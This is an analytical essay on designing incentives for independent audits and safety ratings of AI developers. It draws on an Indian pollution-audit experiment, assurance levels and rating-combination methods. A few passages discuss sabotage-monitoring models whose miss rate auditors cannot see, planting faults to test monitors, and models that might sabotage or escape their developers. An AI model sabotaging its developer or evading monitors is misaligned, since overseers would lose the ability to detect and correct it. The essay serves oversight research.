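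But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly moved about half of them to the new system for two years. It had four parts:

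- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

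Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants still under the old system, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported nearly 85% of readings within the legal limits, but the colleges found 56%. For airborne dust, the auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

Under the new system, the gap between the auditors' and the colleges' compliance figures shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants it was assigned than at the plants that hired it. So the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

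About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than in the comparison group, almost entirely because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because truthful reports were much more likely to bring severe penalties for the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

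Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the people who checked them.

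### Could AI developers have assigned auditors?

A public body could collect a fee from each large developer, choose the auditors and pay them from the pooled fees. Developers could then no longer hire the most lenient auditor, and auditors would not lose business for reporting bad news.

Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms could measure the same pollutants. Few organisations can audit a leading AI developer, and they would need time to learn how each company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex work such as financial auditing, which would also make sense here. Even if auditors are paid from a common fund, they might hope for a job at the developer.

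Current American rules mostly let developers choose their auditors. Illinois was the first state to require yearly outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must retain an independent auditor there from January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that California will require AI auditors to be on a state register and that Virginia is studying how to license them. A register can exclude unqualified auditors, but registered auditors still need to please clients who can replace them.

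The federal government has relied on a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six companies signed with the White House on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The criticism is fair, although Desai's firm sells AI audits and might benefit from stricter qualifications.

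The government could also do the checking itself. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) proposes that federal examiners test each large developer's models, inspect its safety practices, and judge whether its safety framework is adequate and whether the company follows it. The federal standards could never fall below a level already set. This would address two faults, because developers couldn't choose their examiner or gain by promising less. But the government would need to hire enough experts, and developers could still lobby over what the standards say.

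### Checking private evidence

Even an honest auditor can't tell careful work from good writing by reading only published documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an auditor has seen and how far others can rely on the conclusions.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can catch | What it can miss |
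|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Tests through the model's interface, with safety filters on or off, and the company's own statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Some access to the models' inner workings, samples of training and test logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Cherry-picked test results and ignored rules, in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
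| AAL-3, high | Years. Full access to all models, relevant staff and internal messages about safety | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Checks on the computer hardware, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

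Suppose a developer says its new model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests on the model and takes the company's word for everything else. At AAL-2, it repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads the records of the decision to release the model, and checks that customers are using the same model it tested. At AAL-3, it would watch the company make such decisions. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor has to assume the company may be trying to cheat, such as a treaty between the United States and China.

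Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all advanced developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027. AAL-3 and AAL-4 would be feasible by then only with heavy investment. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. An audit costing $1 million would take only 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest developer covered by the Illinois law.

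Private evidence makes real safety work count for more in the grade. In the two-task model, if each unit of safety work added 0.5 points instead of 0.3, the reward would have to reach 6, rather than 2, before shared staff abandoned safety work. This assumes auditors can recognise good safety work.

The many people who wrote the paper include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models and could gain from more demand for audits. Brundage leads AVERI, a think tank that promotes auditing. He writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it plans to run some pilot audits but not to become a regular auditor.

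Since January, developers have agreed to more outside access. In May, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), companies may supply versions with fewer safeguards or none, which lets testers see what a model could do if its safeguards failed. These tests focus on national security, so they cover only part of what a safety rating would need.

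The heads of leading AI companies have also committed to hosting "embedded assessments", in which outside evaluators get access much like an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators start by examining how developers monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. It also recommends detailed public reports at least quarterly. This access could go well beyond AAL-1, depending on terms such as what evaluators may publish and whom they can alert if they find something serious.

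Two weaknesses remain at the lower levels. An audit can go out of date within days if the developer changes the model, so Brundage and colleagues want its conclusions to expire when the conditions behind them no longer hold. They also require funding from someone other than the developer only at AAL-3 and above. Given what happened in Gujarat, that threshold seems too high for an audit that decides a reward. A shared fund could pay for AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits too.

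### When the auditor can't judge either

The auditors and the colleges in Gujarat knew how to measure dust, but AI auditors often don't have a test they can trust. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

Suppose a developer uses a second AI model to monitor its AI agents for sabotage. An auditor confirms that the monitor checked every session and correctly flagged 20 cases, and that staff dealt with all of them. If the monitor catches 90% of sabotage, there were about 22 cases and it missed two. If it catches 10%, there were about 200 and it missed 180. The auditor sees the same 20 flags either way and couldn't tell the difference even with full access to the company's records.

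Repeating the audit doesn't solve this. A second auditor who relies on the same monitor will find the same 20 cases, so the two audits would agree perfectly even if both were badly wrong.

Planting faults could help. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. An AI auditor could similarly plant 50 acts of sabotage in the developer's systems. If the monitor caught 45, that would be some reason to trust it. A public body could also test auditors by giving them models with hidden flaws. But a capable model might sabotage its developer in ways that nobody thought to plant, so a good result would be weak evidence about the cases that worry people most.

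### Combining several ratings

Averaging several raters' grades partly cancels out their errors if the raters make different mistakes. In the earlier example of two developers with close scores, the worse one got the higher grade about 41% of the time. Averaging the grades of four equally accurate raters reduces this to about 32% if their errors are independent.

*ESG Confusion and Stock Returns* (Berg, Koelbel and colleagues, 2022) uses other raters' scores in a more powerful way, to estimate how strongly companies' ESG performance is related to their share returns. Random errors in a rating make this relationship look weaker than it is, because some companies score high only by luck.

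To see how the correction works, suppose that raters A and B each give a company its true quality plus an error. Let *V* be the variance of true quality across companies and *N* the variance of A's errors. If each extra point of true quality goes with *β* extra points of return, a standard analysis of A's scores finds only

*β* × *V* / (*V* + *N*)

The correction uses B's scores to isolate the part of A's scores that reflects something both raters can see. It divides the covariance between returns and B's scores by the covariance between A's scores and B's. If the raters' errors are unrelated to each other and to returns, the first covariance is *βV* and the second is *V*, so their ratio is *β*, the true figure.

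If the raters make some of the same mistakes, their errors have a covariance of their own, *C*, and the correction gives

*β* × *V* / (*V* + *C*)

Suppose the true figure is 2 and *V* and *N* are both 1. The standard analysis gives 1, while the correction gives 2 if the raters' errors are unrelated. If half the variance in each rater's errors comes from a shared source, *C* is 0.5 and the correction gives only 1.33. If the errors are identical, it gives 1, which is no better than using A alone.

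Berg and colleagues applied this method to seven raters' scores for 1,297 companies between 2015 and 2020. The median estimate of the link between ESG performance and share returns rose by a factor of 2.1. The correction also changed which companies looked best and worst. It moved 46% of the companies in the first fifth of MSCI's ranking out of that fifth.

In simulations, the method beat simple averaging, which gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. This difference matters because some of the seven ratings were far noisier than others. The researchers also checked whether different groups of raters gave consistent answers, and dropped raters until the answers were consistent. This check can expose a rater that copies another, but it can fail if all the raters make the same mistake.

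AI safety ratings don't yet meet the conditions for this method, which requires many companies, raters whose errors are unrelated, and an outcome to compare the scores with. The four AI ratings examined earlier have few companies in common and rely on some of the same evidence, and there is no agreed outcome to compare them with.

Simple averaging also helps less when raters share errors. If half the variance of each rater's errors comes from a common source, averaging four raters reduces the worse developer's chance of winning only from 41% to 38%, and adding more raters barely helps. A payer that wants to combine ratings should therefore have the raters gather evidence separately, even though four separate AAL-2 audits of one developer would cost at least $4 million at the price above.

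Even fully independent raters can all reward the wrong thing. If every rater gives credit for a well-written framework, averaging their grades produces a more precise measure of how well developers write frameworks.

### Paying for single items

A total score lets a developer make up for a dangerous weakness with strengths elsewhere. Suppose a government scores two developers on four equally weighted items, each out of 100:

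| Item | Required minimum | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | 95 | 70 |
| Transparency | None | 90 | 65 |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 60 | 85 | 75 |
| Protection against theft of the model | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Average | – | 75 | 70 |

If the contract goes to the developer with the higher average, Developer A wins, although its model would be fairly easy to steal. B could overtake A by gaining 11 points each on its framework and its transparency, which might require little more than better documents. Neither developer needs to improve its security to win. If the government enforces the minimums, A can't get the contract until it improves its protection against theft.

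A second checker should also be able to repeat the check for each required item. A security score of 60 is still partly someone's opinion. A better requirement might be that a hired team of hackers, given two weeks and an ordinary employee's access, can't copy the model. Another might be that an outside auditor gets similar results when it repeats a random sample of the developer's own safety tests.

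Gujarat's accuracy bonus followed this principle, though it went to the auditors. The regulator could calculate it from pairs of readings without judging the auditor's overall quality. The evidence on rewarding the rated company this way is less direct, but factories in Indonesia and China cut pollution when officials graded them mainly on measured emissions.

If rewards are tied to single items, developers may neglect whatever isn't on the list, and they have no reason to do better once they pass an item. They may also train a model to pass a particular test without making it safer. Brundage and colleagues recommend running tests in secure environments where the company can't watch or influence them. A payer could also choose items at random from a long list after the developer has finished its work, much as the colleges in Gujarat chose readings to repeat.

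The hardest problem is safety work that nobody can yet measure, such as preventing a very capable model from escaping its developer's control. A payer can't set a pass mark for such work. The two-task model suggests that if the payer rewards only measurable work, developers may move researchers away from the rest. This is a reason to keep the reward modest and to pay separately for research into better tests.

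### Ratings as information only

Governments could also leave AI safety ratings as public information, with no official reward attached. Developers would then have less reason to game the ratings. Raters could say that they don't know whether a method works, which is difficult when a contract depends on a yes or no. Readers could compare raters who specialise in different topics and learn from their disagreements.

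Information can change how companies behave without an official reward. Indonesia's pollution rating seems to have done this in its early years, though fear of the regulator may have helped. In Gujarat, more truthful audits led to cleaner plants mainly where the penalties were severe, which suggests that good information may do little if nobody acts on it.

A rating published without a reward can acquire one later. Morningstar's globe ratings gave funds no legal advantage, but investors moved billions of dollars in response to them. A bank or a large customer could start relying on an AI safety rating without asking the rater. Raters should therefore state what they examined and what they left out, as Desai recommends for audits, and put an expiry date on their conclusions.

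A government could start with published ratings and add payments later, one item at a time. Before paying for an item, it could require two auditors, neither chosen nor paid by the developer, to test it separately and get similar results. It should also require evidence that the test catches planted faults, because two auditors can get similar results from a test that doesn't work.
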